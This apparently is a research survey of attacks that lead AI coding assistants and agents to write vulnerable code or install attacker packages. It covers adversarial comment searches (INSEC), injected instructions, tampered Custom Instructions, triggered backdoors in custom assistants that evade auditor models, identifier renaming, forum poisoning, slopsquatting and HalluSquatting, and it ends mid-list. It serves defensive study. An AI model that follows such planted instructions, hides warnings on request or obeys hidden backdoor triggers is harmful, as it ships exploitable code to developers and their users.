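The ratio is a poor guide to which model is safest. Granite-4.0-H-Micro and StarCoder2-Instruct have almost the same shift, but Granite's ratio is nearly three times as high because it made fewer mistakes on ordinary tasks. If Granite had written 24 flawed programs on those tasks instead of 12, its ratio would have halved even if it had responded to the insecure comments in the same way.

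The size of the model made no clear difference. The largest, CodeLlama-13B, had one of the lowest rates, but a model with 7 billion parameters had an equally low rate. Instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions, cannot explain the result either. Munir and colleagues compared three pairs of models before and after this training, and the tuned version had the lower rate in each pair, by 2.7, 3.7 and 8.1 points. A model without this training continues text, and the most likely continuation of a comment is presumably code that does what the comment describes.

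The comment's position hardly mattered either. In a smaller test with 30 programs and two models, moving it to the top or bottom of the file changed the vulnerability rate by at most about seven percentage points. This would help an attacker, who cannot know which part of a file a developer will be working on.

### A request that the model refused until it was a comment

Munir and colleagues also give an example from a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which they tried in July 2026. Many websites keep a record for each user that includes whether the user is an administrator. The researchers asked the model directly for code that would let a visitor's input set the administrator fields, and it refused. They then stated the same aim in a TODO comment in an unfinished program, and the model wrote the code. This flaw, known as mass assignment (CWE-915), could let an ordinary visitor become an administrator.

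The model plausibly didn't refuse because a half-written program with a note about what to do next looks like ordinary work. But this is a single example, which Munir and colleagues did not include in their measurements, so it doesn't show how often presenting a request this way would work. It also doesn't show that the model would obey a comment in a stranger's file, because the researchers themselves had asked it to complete the program.

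### How much of the effect comes from the comment

The same difficulty affects the main experiment. Its prompt told the models to complete every part of the program marked with a TODO comment, so following the insecure comment was part of the user's request. Even a model that perfectly separated its user's wishes from other people's text would have had reason to write the insecure code. A real attack would combine a harmless request from the developer with an instruction in someone else's file, and Munir and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this.

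Many of the comments also described tasks that are insecure by nature. The researchers' printed example describes a page that runs an operating-system command named by the visitor. A model that follows this comment exactly writes a vulnerable program. To avoid the flaw, it would have to refuse or add a restriction that the comment doesn't mention, such as a short list of permitted commands. Asking for a login page and checking whether a comment makes the model build it unsafely is a different test.

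The comparison with ordinary tasks exaggerates the effect, because most of those tasks offered little opportunity for a security mistake. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested six commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI on tasks where security mattered. With no attacker involved, an average of 21.8% of their code was safe. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable, but models can evidently write mostly unsafe code on such tasks without a malicious comment.

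A fairer experiment would use each program twice and change only the comment. Munir and colleagues say they did not do this because they had no matching secure version of each task, and because their detectors might have flagged the surrounding code whichever comment it contained. The second reason suggests that some of the flaws they counted may have been in the surrounding code, which the researchers had written. Existing code can also influence what a model adds. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that frontier coding agents write less secure code beside insecure code, even when nobody has planted an instruction.

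The result holds up better against doubts about the detectors. The set of known patterns might have matched the flaws requested in the comments too closely, so Munir and colleagues recalculated the rates without it. Eight models still had rates of about 62–79%, and the other two about 46–54%.

The experiment did not include a leading commercial model or a finished coding product. The standing instructions and filters in such products might stop some attacks, and their makers have invested more in safety. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) gives a rough idea of the difference, though it measured harmful actions instead of flaws in code. It used 30 cases in which material such as emails, files and web pages contained malicious instructions. The attack succeeded in 23.3% of cases against OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

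The experiment therefore shows that small open-weight models nearly always write insecure code when the task calls for it, and rarely add a safeguard unprompted. This is useful to an attacker who can get a model to treat a comment as part of the task. The experiment does not show how often a comment in a downloaded library would change the code a developer receives.

### Finding a comment by trial and error

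Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, gave completion tools the same tasks with and without an attack, a comparison that Munir and colleagues did not make. Each task could be solved securely or insecurely. Their attack, INSEC, inserts a short comment on the line above where the tool is about to write.

They define the vulnerability rate of a completion tool G as

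vulRate(G) = E₍ₚ,ₛ₎ [ E_c [ V(p + c + s) ] ]

Here p is the code before the cursor, s is the code after it, and c is the tool's completion, so p + c + s is the finished program. V is 1 if a detector finds the flaw in that program and 0 otherwise. E means the average. The inner one gives the share of vulnerable completions for one task, and the outer one averages those shares over all tasks. For example, if a tool completes four tasks 100 times each, and 90, 80, 100 and 30 of the completions are vulnerable, its rate is 75%.

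The attacker needs to find a comment that raises this rate. INSEC can search for one even if the attacker can't see inside the tool, as long as they can send the tool code and read what comes back. The search starts with a pool of comments, some random, some telling the model to use an insecure function, and some suggesting that the program has already checked the visitor's input. INSEC randomly changes parts of each comment, tries the old and new versions on practice tasks, and scores them by how often the tool writes vulnerable code. It keeps the best comments and repeats the process, then picks the final one using a separate set of tasks.

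The search helped more in some cases than in others. A plain instruction made CodeLlama-7B use an encryption key of outdated length every time, so the search could not raise the rate. For a flaw that lets visitors read files outside the intended folder, the search raised the rate of vulnerable code from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct from 65% to 96%. For a memory error in C, no starting comment got the small model StarCoder-3B above 14%, but the search raised the rate to 63%.

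The most effective comments typically mixed recognisable words with fragments of code, foreign characters and emoji, and most made little sense to a person. But the attack on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct worked about as well when the researchers restricted the search to the basic characters on an English keyboard.

Jenko and colleagues tested 16 types of weakness, each in one of five programming languages. On average, INSEC raised the vulnerability rate by around 50 percentage points. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the rate rose from about 22% to 73%. Finding a comment for that model cost no more than $5.80 per type of weakness. The researchers estimate that renting hardware to do the same for an open-weight model would cost $6–12.

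An attacker could also search for a comment on one model and use it on another. Comments developed for StarCoder-3B and CodeLlama-7B raised GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's rate to 55% and 59%. They were less effective than comments developed on the target itself, but the attacker could run the whole search without sending the target's owner thousands of suspicious requests.

The attack adds its comment to every request, even those unrelated to security, so the comment must not noticeably worsen ordinary suggestions. The researchers compared the share of programming problems each tool solved with and without the comment. The relative drop was below 22% for every tool and close to zero for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and GitHub Copilot. Stronger models seem better at ignoring the comment when it isn't relevant.

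These results are better evidence than those of Munir and colleagues that a comment can change whether a model writes safe or unsafe code. The detector was also more reliable, since the researchers ran CodeQL with rules chosen for the flaw they were trying to produce. They checked 50 programs by hand and found that 98% of the flaws it reported were real. But the final test had only four tasks for each type of weakness, so the averages depend on a few programming situations. The study used a June 2024 version of Copilot and did not cover coding agents.

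### What the attack adds to a malicious plug-in

To use INSEC, an attacker has to place the comment directly above the point where the tool will write. The comment worked less well in other positions, so leaving it somewhere in a public file would probably not be enough. Jenko and colleagues showed one way to insert it, using a plug-in for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. Once installed, the plug-in alters the developer's copy of the Copilot extension so that the extension adds the comment to every request.

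One objection is that such a plug-in can already run any command the developer can, as Jenko and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker in that position could immediately steal passwords or install other malicious software, without waiting for a language model to write a flawed query.

An attacker might still prefer the flawed query if the real targets are the people who will use the developer's software. The flaw can reach them when the developer releases the program, and it stays in the code after someone removes the plug-in. Stolen passwords and unfamiliar programs are also more likely to be noticed than the flaw.

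However, the plug-in could insert the same flaw directly into the source files. It would have to find a suitable place and write code that fits, but an attacker could use another language model for that. With INSEC, the attack takes less work and the developer approves the flawed code, which is a modest advantage for someone who already controls the computer.

The attack would be more useful to someone who could change the developer's requests but not run commands. Jenko and colleagues mention intercepting requests and running a service that passes them on to a commercial model. But an attacker who also handles the replies could change the code on its way back. The experiments are stronger evidence of how models respond to comments than that criminals would choose this method. The researchers did not try to distribute the plug-in to real users.

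### Plain instructions in the prompt

The attacker may not need an elaborate search. In *MaPPing Your Model*, Heibel and Lowd (2024) added fewer than 500 bytes of plain English to a programming prompt and used the same text for every model. They call this a Malicious Programming Prompt (MaPP).

In the first experiment, models solved the 164 problems in HumanEval while following one of three extra instructions. One made supposedly random numbers predictable, which could let an attacker guess secret keys. Another printed information about the computer. The most complicated made the program use more memory each time it ran, until the computer had none left. These are the results for the memory instruction:

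| Model | Solved without the instruction | Solved with it | Programs containing the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.5% | 32.1% | 97.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.2% | 52.8% | 63.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.9% | 70.7% | 99.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 80.9% | 100.0% |

GPT-3.5 often included only half of the flaw. GPT-4o included the whole flaw every time and still solved most of the problems. It solved slightly more problems with either of the simpler instructions than without one. Heibel and Lowd conclude that making models more capable won't prevent the attack, because models that follow instructions better also follow the attacker's better. INSEC's results are consistent with this, since stronger models lost less of their ordinary ability under attack.

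The second experiment used 16 tasks with well-known types of weakness. Without the added text, the models wrote only a few vulnerable programs. With it, every model wrote vulnerable code for at least 12 of the 16 tasks (75%), and GPT-4o did so for all of them. The tasks were the same in both conditions, so the added text is the likely cause, but each model wrote only one program per task in each condition.

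The instructions gave false but ordinary reasons for the insecure choice, such as compatibility with an old system or convenience during testing. Some companies have old systems that need such exceptions, and a model usually cannot check whether the stated reason is true. The researchers also put the instruction in the user's own message, which a model has the most reason to follow. An attacker would have to get the text into that message or find a less trusted place where it still works. One candidate is a file of standing rules for a coding agent, although an attacker who can edit that file may be able to make the agent run commands instead.

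### A stolen account or a malicious browser extension

*Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that start from access criminals already buy and sell. In the first attack, the criminal logs in to a developer's ChatGPT account with the developer's password. ChatGPT adds the text in its Custom Instructions setting to the user's prompts in every conversation. In June 2025, the researchers found that changing this text did not trigger an alert, even from a computer on another continent. The text also did not appear in the chat, so the developer would have to open the settings to see it.

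An account thief generally can't run commands on the victim's computer, so the objection to INSEC's plug-in is weaker here. Changing the setting lets the thief influence software outside the account.

The researchers tested GPT-4o on 13 classes of weakness. For some, such as careless handling of uploaded files, the model wrote vulnerable code without any attack. For others, such as weak encryption keys, it did so when directly instructed. It ignored a direct request to write database queries that allow SQL injection, and when asked why, it replied that safe queries were a critical best practice.

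GPT-4o had resisted an instruction to leave out a protection, so the researchers instead told it to use a function that was supposed to clean the visitor's input but removed the wrong character. The model used the function, and the resulting program was open to SQL injection. This suggests that GPT-4o was more reliable at recognising a familiar unsafe pattern than at checking whether the code it was given worked.

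Sometimes the model wrote the vulnerable code but warned the user about it. In some cases, telling it not to mention the instruction removed the warning. In others, the researchers told it to replace the name of the flaw with a nonsense phrase, and it warned of a "classic banana overload vulnerability". A developer who saw this warning might investigate, but could not look up the phrase.

In the second attack, the developer has installed a malicious browser extension that sends a copy of each request to the attacker's model, which has instructions to write a vulnerable version of the code. The attack does not influence ChatGPT, and the page still shows its normal answer. When the developer clicks the button to copy the code, the extension puts the attacker's version on the clipboard. Reading the answer in the browser would not reveal the change, so the developer has to check the code after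 pasting it.

Ryu and colleagues then asked 21 people to use ChatGPT for two tasks, storing website comments in a database and encrypting text. Seven of the eight people with altered Custom Instructions submitted code with both planted flaws, as did ten of the 13 with the malicious extension. Most participants were graduate students with formal security training, so inexperience doesn't obviously explain the results.

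The groups were small, though, and the tasks were short exercises with no colleague to review the code. The study also had no group that used an untampered ChatGPT, so it can't show how many people would have submitted similar flaws anyway. The attack probably did cause the SQL injection flaws, since GPT-4o had resisted writing them even when told to.

A stored preference can have a similar effect to Custom Instructions. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Gemini with insecure coding preferences in their long-term memories and found 29 prompts for ChatGPT and 28 for Gemini that led to vulnerable code only when such a preference was present. Businesses have already used prefilled links to try to plant preferences for their products in assistants' memories. If the same method works for coding preferences, an attacker may be able to plant them without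 the victim's password.

### A custom assistant that calls vulnerable code safe

Some assistants come with instructions that the user did not write and cannot normally see. OpenAI and Google let people configure a version of their chatbot for a particular job, such as reviewing code, and share it with others. In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied attacks by the person who configures the assistant.

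A system called ARIA writes hidden instructions that let an assistant work normally until a trigger appears. In one test, the assistant was meant to identify vulnerabilities in code. The trigger was an odd piece of syntax, such as an unclosed comment, and the hidden instruction made the assistant answer "safe" whenever the code contained it. An attacker could publish the assistant and then send code containing the trigger to a company that used the assistant for code reviews.

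ARIA uses one model to draft the instructions and tests each draft on the model under attack. It checks whether the assistant still does its normal job, whether the trigger works, and whether the same model, acting as a security auditor, notices anything wrong. It then uses the results to guide the next draft. In a code generation example, the auditor rejected a first version with an obvious trigger. The second version described the unsafe behaviour as an advanced feature for processing web pages, and the auditor found no risk.

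Assistants with hidden instructions, tested on four commercial models, called vulnerable Python code safe in an average of 92.7% of cases when the trigger was present. The rate was 100% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, 88.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81.8% for Mistral Large 3. The trigger almost never produced this answer when the instructions were honest, so the hidden instructions were responsible.

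The attack was much less reliable in other programming languages, with average success rates of about 45% for C and C++, 50% for JavaScript and 59% for Go. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called vulnerable C++ code safe in only 4.8% of triggered cases, while GPT-5.4 did so for Go in 84.2% of cases. Success also depended on the task. When the assistant wrote code instead of reviewing it, ARIA produced cross-site scripting vulnerabilities in an average of 88.7% of triggered cases and SQL injection vulnerabilities in 57.5%.

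When Chen and colleagues had models audit the finished instructions, the models missed the backdoor in 60–100% of runs. This is partly to be expected, because ARIA had revised the instructions until an auditor stopped objecting. Developing the instructions took about 5 to 95 minutes and cost $0.41 to $23.21 for each task and model.

Separating instructions from data would not solve this problem, because the attacker is the assistant's operator, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. Users usually cannot check those instructions, since these platforms hide them to protect the work of honest creators. A cautious user could give the same code to an ordinary version of the model, without the hidden instruction. But even with honest instructions, the four models classified the code in this test correctly only 46.3% of the time on average, so a second verdict of "safe" would be weak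 reassurance.

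## Harmless-looking context that leads to vulnerable code

A filter can look for comments that ask for insecure code, even when they give a plausible reason. Some attacks make no such request. The attacker renames a variable or adds a few meaningless characters to a correct example, and the model introduces a flaw it would otherwise have avoided. Because the planted text contains no instruction, separating instructions from data would not stop these attacks either.

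### A renamed variable in a shared project

Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *XOXO*, surveyed popular coding assistants and intercepted the traffic between them and their models. Every assistant automatically included code in its prompts that the programmer had not selected, without recording who had written it. None let the programmer see or limit what it gathered.

Cross-origin context poisoning (XOXO) exploits this. Štorek and colleagues demonstrated it on GitHub Copilot, in a website built with Django, a popular Python toolkit. The attacker, a contributor to the project, expects a colleague to add a search feature. The attacker knows which file the feature will go in and that Copilot reads the whole file. In that file, the attacker renames the variable `USE_RAW_QUERIES` to `RAW_QUERIES` wherever it occurs, so the program runs exactly as before.

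The colleague then downloads the latest version of the project and asks Copilot to write the search feature. With the old name in the file, Copilot used Django's own functions, which make a visitor's text safe. With the new name, it put the visitor's text straight into an SQL query, the same mistake the careless programmer made with the shop's website.

Copilot wrote the vulnerable version consistently over several sessions. It still did so when the researchers moved the variable to another file and imported it. Copilot's chat ran with very little randomness, so an attacker could test a name in advance and expect the same answer later. The vulnerable code also got past the filter GitHub had given Copilot to block such suggestions. The attack worked on versions 1.239 to 1.243. Štorek and colleagues reported it to GitHub, which has since addressed it.

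### Searching for a harmful name

A project contains many names, and an attacker could replace each of them with thousands of others. Štorek and colleagues narrow the search by measuring the model's confidence, which they define as the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer:

α(c) = (1/|y|) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | c, y₍<ₜ₎)

Here c is the code the model reads, y is its answer, and |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. p(yₜ | c, y₍<ₜ₎) is the probability the model gave to token t after reading c and writing the earlier tokens. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls as the probability falls, so a lower α means a less confident answer.

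Earlier research had found that models tend to be more confident when they are right. A renaming that lowers confidence may therefore bring the model closer to a mistake. Štorek and colleagues also found that two renamings that each lower confidence tend to lower it further together. If g₁ and g₂ are the renamings, then usually

α(g₁g₂(c)) ≤ min( α(g₁(c)), α(g₂(c)) )

This is a statistical tendency, which researchers confirmed on open-weight models with two sets of programming problems. It means the attacker doesn't have to try every combination. A list of 1,000 possible renamings contains almost 500,000 pairs, but the attacker can start with the few renamings that had the largest effect on their own.

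The search first tries renamings one at a time, records the model's confidence after each, and stops if one makes the model fail. Otherwise it combines them, starting with the one that lowered confidence most and checking the model's answer after each addition. If the model still answers correctly, the search draws new names and starts again, up to a query limit.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model writes a secure login check with a confidence of −0.20.

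1. The search tries three renamings separately. Confidence falls to −0.28 with A and −0.25 with B, and rises to −0.19 with C. The code is secure each time.
2. The search applies A and then adds B. Confidence falls to −0.36, and the model leaves out a check, so the search stops.

In this example, the typical probability of a token falls only from about 82% to 70%, so the model still assigns fairly high probabilities to the tokens in its vulnerable answer. The formula also doesn't measure security, so it leads the search towards mistakes of any kind, and the attacker needs separate tests to find the useful ones.

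### Bugs and vulnerabilities in eight models

To test the attack on eight models, Štorek and colleagues imitated an assistant's prompt. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and six open-weight models with 6.7 to 33 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a problem to solve and three solved problems chosen at random from the same set, with instructions to follow the naming style of the solved problems and reuse their functions where possible. The researchers counted only problems that the model had solved correctly before the attack.

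The researchers counted a bug when the new program failed at least one functional test. They counted a vulnerability when the program passed every functional test but failed a security test. The paper's three headline figures mix these outcomes differently:

| Average success rate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 83.67% | Bugs, in two sets of ordinary Python problems |
| 52.26% | Vulnerabilities, in one set of security tasks |
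| 73.20% | All three sets together, two of which measure bugs |

The last figure is (2 × 83.67 + 52.26) / 3. For an attacker who wants to break into the finished software, the relevant figure is 52.26%, because a program that gives wrong results is usually useless to an intruder and may fail the developer's own tests.

That figure is based on few tasks. Without an attack, the models solved only 36–52% of the security tasks. These rates are consistent with a set of 25 tasks. If there were 25, GPT-4.1's success rate of 50% would be six tasks out of 12, and Claude's 40% would be four out of ten.

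Using the model's confidence to guide the search for names helped less than one might expect. Claude's maker does not reveal token probabilities, so for that model the researchers tried one name after another without guidance. On the open-weight models, guided search raised the success rate for bugs by at most 8.79 percentage points over this unguided method, and for one model it did slightly worse on vulnerabilities. Models seem to be so sensitive to names that an attacker with enough tries will find a harmful one anyway. But attacks for vulnerabilities needed about 2,900 to 5,900 queries on average, so the results don't suggest that an ordinary renaming is likely to cause a flaw.

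In the three cases that Štorek and colleagues examined closely, the model left out or weakened a safeguard. In one, GPT-4.1 wrote a function to check that a link led to the website's own domain. Before the attack, the function accepted `example.com` and anything ending in `.example.com`. After the attack, the model omitted the dot, so the function would also accept `attackerswebsiteexample.com`. In another, Claude stopped making user names safe to display on a web page, which allowed cross-site scripting. A reviewer has to notice that something is missing, which is harder than noticing a suspicious line.

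The renaming itself may be easier to notice, because the search took its new names from a large collection of public code without regard to meaning. In the case involving Claude, a function called `get_url_for_query` became `collection_measures`, a change that a reviewer would have good reason to question. The altered code was nearly identical to the original by a standard measure of similarity, but that measure doesn't account for whether a name makes sense. The renaming in the Copilot demonstration was far more natural.

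### What XOXO requires of the attacker

An XOXO attacker needs permission to change the project. Someone with that permission could also add a vulnerable function directly, much as the malicious plug-in used for INSEC could have edited the source files. Renaming a variable is safer for the attacker, because the change is harmless on its own and the flaw appears later in a colleague's work.

The attacker also needs a copy of the victim's setup, including the assistant, the model and the code the assistant will gather, and has to guess what the colleague will ask for. Štorek and colleagues consider this feasible, because companies tend to standardise on a few assistants and anyone can read an assistant's prompts by intercepting its traffic. But they acknowledge that a name found for one context may not work in another. The Copilot attack still worked after a change of file, which is some evidence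 that a name can work in more than one context. The two commercial models date from October 2024 and April 2025, so the success rates are weak evidence of how the attack would do against current ones.

### A correct forum answer with an odd comment

Programmers often search forums such as Stack Overflow for help with unfamiliar errors, and some assistants now do this for them. Zeng, Go and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants*, describe an attack called HACKODE that needs no access to the victim's project. The attacker finds an unanswered question and posts a working solution. Unlike planted documents that change a chatbot's factual answers, the post contains no falsehood. Its code is correct and secure, but one comment includes a string of odd characters.

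In one example, a user asks why a graphics function returns no data. The posted answer copies the right amount of data into a block of memory. After reading this answer, the assistant writes almost the same code but copies one number too many, which overwrites whatever is stored next to the block. An attacker may be able to use such an error to take control of the computer.

The attacker chooses this flaw in advance and then searches for a string of characters that leads to it. The starting string contains random symbols and the small difference between the correct and the flawed code, so the planted text may hold a fragment of the flaw. The search changes one token at a time, guided by gradients. These are calculations from inside the model that show which changes would make the flawed code more likely. The search first finds a string that works with one fixed prompt. Because the attacker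 can't know how an assistant will phrase its prompt, the search continues with random combinations of questions, instructions and prompt layouts until the string works with three of them at once.

Zeng and colleagues collected 35 real questions that models could not answer without help, and tried to induce five types of flaw, such as reading past the end of a list. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. The average success rate was 84.29%, ranging from 77.14% for Llama 2 to 94.29% for CodeLlama. The strings averaged 33 tokens, or about 3% of the model's input.

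The attack was less reliable on prompts that weren't used in the search. The researchers tried each successful string on five new prompts. Only 37.85% of the strings worked on all five, though 83.58% worked on at least one. Overall, 57.97% of these attempts succeeded.

They also tried the attack on an assistant built with ChatChat, an existing open-source application. They put the answers on local web pages instead of the real forum, to avoid spreading them, and reported a success rate of 75.92%. This again counts only strings that had worked in the main experiment. The percentages for the two models tested correspond to 46 successes from 61 strings. Including the nine questions for which the search had failed lowers the rate to 46 out of 70, or 66%.

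Because HACKODE needs gradients, the attacker must have the victim's model or a closely related one. Zeng and colleagues assume that the company runs an open-weight model, as some companies do to keep their code private. They did not test commercial models. They also didn't test whether the forum's users would accept an answer with a line of gibberish in it, or whether an assistant would choose that answer over others on the live web. An assistant could defeat this version of the attack by deleting comments from the code it retrieves. When the researchers hid the string in a variable name instead of a comment, the success rate on one model fell from 80% to 11.43%.

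### Misleading names and the agents of 2026

*NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that, unlike XOXO, doesn't require permission to change the victim's project or knowledge of the victim's model. The attacker only publishes a Python file on GitHub, after using a coding agent to rename things in it so that they suggest an insecure choice. For example, a name might imply that a visitor's input has already been checked. These names make sense to a reader, unlike many of XOXO's.

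The researchers took files from popular projects and removed lines that security scanners had flagged, which left a gap for an agent to fill. They kept a file only if agents had filled the gap ten times without producing the flaw they were aiming for. They then compared three ways of renaming, using six agents that all ran the same open-weight model, Qwen 3.5 27B:

| Names in the file | Average rate of the intended flaw |
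|---|---|
| Neutral | 6.6% |
| Random | 11.8% |
| Chosen by NameTrap | 31.1% |

Random names are a better baseline than the original files, which had a flaw rate of zero. A file that leads to the flaw 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of never doing so in ten trials, so some of the files were probably less safe than they seemed. Even so, the misleading names clearly had an effect. NameTrap succeeded in 22.5–56.0% of attempts, depending on the agent.

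Chang and colleagues tried XOXO on the same targets, and it succeeded only 2.1% of the time. XOXO's search accepts any mistake, but only one chosen weakness counted as a success here.

Success rates for small commercial models varied with the agent, from 5% to 12% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 8.8% to 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Chang and colleagues did not test the leading models. They found that an attacker could often prepare a file with one model and use it against another. For command injection, in which a visitor can run commands on the server, the file produced the flaw at least once in 171 of 261 combinations of models and agents.

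Seven analysers found none of the intended weaknesses in the renamed files because the files did not contain them yet. After an agent filled the gap, the results from two of these analysers determined whether the attack counted as successful, so a developer who ran both on the finished code would have received a warning for every successful attack. The attack also requires the developer to take the attacker's unfinished file and ask an agent to complete it. The effect might be much weaker if the agent only read the file for reference while working on something else.

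In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 145 tasks from real vulnerabilities and gave protective functions neutral names, without searching for the most damaging ones. This lowered the share of working, secure programs by 3.1 percentage points, and by 4.6 points on web tasks. Models evidently rely only modestly on names to recognise safeguards. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found a related weakness in a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, which kept plausible but wrong names when it reconstructed deliberately scrambled code. That study did not test whether the names led to security flaws.

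### Insecure code as an example to follow

An attacker can also plant code that is itself vulnerable and let the model copy it. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) plants such code in a store of examples that an assistant searches. Each planted example does the same job as a legitimate one and keeps its names where possible, but contains a chosen weakness. Some versions add comments that falsely describe the code as secure. This gives a scanner more to detect than a renamed file does, because the planted code already contains the flaw.

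The best evidence that the leading models copy flaws comes from *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, a study without an attacker. Agents wrote missing code in real C and C++ projects. Each of 20 tasks had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

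The agents needed the surrounding code to do these tasks. When they instead wrote a new web application alongside unrelated ones, the presence of insecure applications reduced the share of correct and secure programs by only 3.4 percentage points compared with having no other applications there. Yu and colleagues found an effect of similar size. One insecure example raised the share of working but exploitable programs by 6.3 points, even though the context still contained a proper safeguard. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by 0.6 points.

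The agents could often identify the flaws they copied. When the researchers asked three of the agents to review the flawed C and C++ code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Without being asked, no agent mentioned the flaw in more than 11.8% of cases, and three of the five never did. Telling the agents to be careful with existing code narrowed but did not close the gap between secure and insecure projects, and telling them to follow the project's style widened it. Developers often have good reasons to ask for a consistent style, but that instruction would help an attacker who had planted flawed code for the agent to imitate.

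## Invented package and repository names that attackers register

A coding agent can install an attacker's code even when nobody has planted anything for it to read. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker who can predict the made-up name can publish a package under it. Anyone who then follows the model's advice installs the attacker's package.

### From a made-up name to running code

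Programmers install packages by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model writes the install command by choosing likely tokens, and without a search tool it can't check that the package exists. Package names follow conventions, so a model can easily combine familiar parts into a plausible name that no package has. Researchers call this package hallucination.

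For example, according to Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, a model merged the names of two real JavaScript tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, into `react-codeshift`, which did not exist. Other mistakes involve packages with two names. The Python package for extracting tables from PDF files is `tabula-py`, but programs load it with `import tabula`, so a model may tell the user to install `tabula`. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, found that this name belongs to an unrelated tool for formatting text tables, last released in 2012.

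Registering invented names is called slopsquatting, a term modelled on typosquatting, in which attackers register likely misspellings of popular packages. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the term to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

The attacker asks one or more models many programming questions, finds the recommended package names that nobody has registered, and uploads malicious packages under those names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, points out that anyone with an email address can do this, because neither registry reviews first-time uploads. A package on npm can include a script that runs during installation, so the attacker's code may run before the programmer uses the package. The attacker does not alter the model or add anything to its context, so a scan of either would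 find nothing wrong.

### How often models invent packages

The standard measurement comes from *We Have a Package for You!*, which Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and looked for packages that did not exist. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models were invented. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. Churilov notes that 81% of these came from only one model, so about a fifth came from two or more.

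Those models date from 2023 and 2024. In April 2026, Churilov put the same roughly 40,000 questions to five newer ones: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 3.6–5.0% of the packages named did not exist, and 2.2–3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package. DeepSeek V3.2's rate of 4.8% was within the range of the commercial models.

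These figures don't show that commercial models have improved since 2024. Churilov's original rates were about 4.6–6.1%. Checking every name against the live registries lowered them by about a fifth, partly by removing correct `import` lines for packages with two names from the count. The 2024 study didn't make that check, so its 5.2% is more comparable with the uncorrected rates.

Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters. On average, 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. For one small Qwen model, the share across all its output was almost half. Retrieving information for the models before they answered cut the Python average to 11.5%. Someone who runs a small model on a laptop may therefore face a risk similar to that of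 the open models of 2024.

An attacker who can add text to a model's context can make the model invent names more often. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) tested this with skills, which are sets of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Innocent-looking text in a skill raised the rate of risky installations in three coding agents from below 3.5% to between 60% and 91%. The attack in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) is meant to have the same effect, but it uses files of coding rules. Both methods lack slopsquatting's main advantage, which is that the attacker doesn't need access to anything the model reads.

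### The same wrong names from different models

The five models in Churilov's test had 104 invented package names in common, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These were less than 5% of the 2,282 different names the models invented, but they accounted for 42% (2,699) of the 6,363 times a model gave an invented name. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

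Churilov suggests that the overlap arises because the companies train on much of the same public text, including tutorials that refer to a package by an informal name, and because models extend naming conventions to cases where they don't apply. If so, one company retraining its own model wouldn't stop other companies' models from inventing the same names.

Each shared name appeared 26 times on average in almost 200,000 answers, or about 130 times per million. Few programmers would ever see a particular name, but an attacker needs only a few victims among the many people who ask models for code. The rate in real use could be higher or lower, because the test questions were not a sample of what programmers ask. Churilov estimates the cost of querying the models at about $1,160, and uploading packages is free.

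### HalluSquatting: the wrong owner for a real project

Models also invent addresses for projects that do exist. An address on GitHub, the most popular site for sharing code, consists of an owner and a project name. Users tend to remember only the project's name and leave the agent to supply the owner. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, describe an attack on this habit, which they call adversarial HalluSquatting:

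1. The attacker picks a project from GitHub's public list of trending repositories.
2. The attacker asks several models, many times over, for the command that downloads the project, and counts which owners they name.
3. The attacker chooses a common wrong answer that nobody has registered as a GitHub username, opens an account under it, and creates a project with the expected name. The files contain instructions for agents.
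4. A user asks a coding agent to download the project and gives only its name. The agent fills in the wrong owner and downloads the attacker's version.
5. The agent reads the files and may follow the instructions, an indirect prompt injection.

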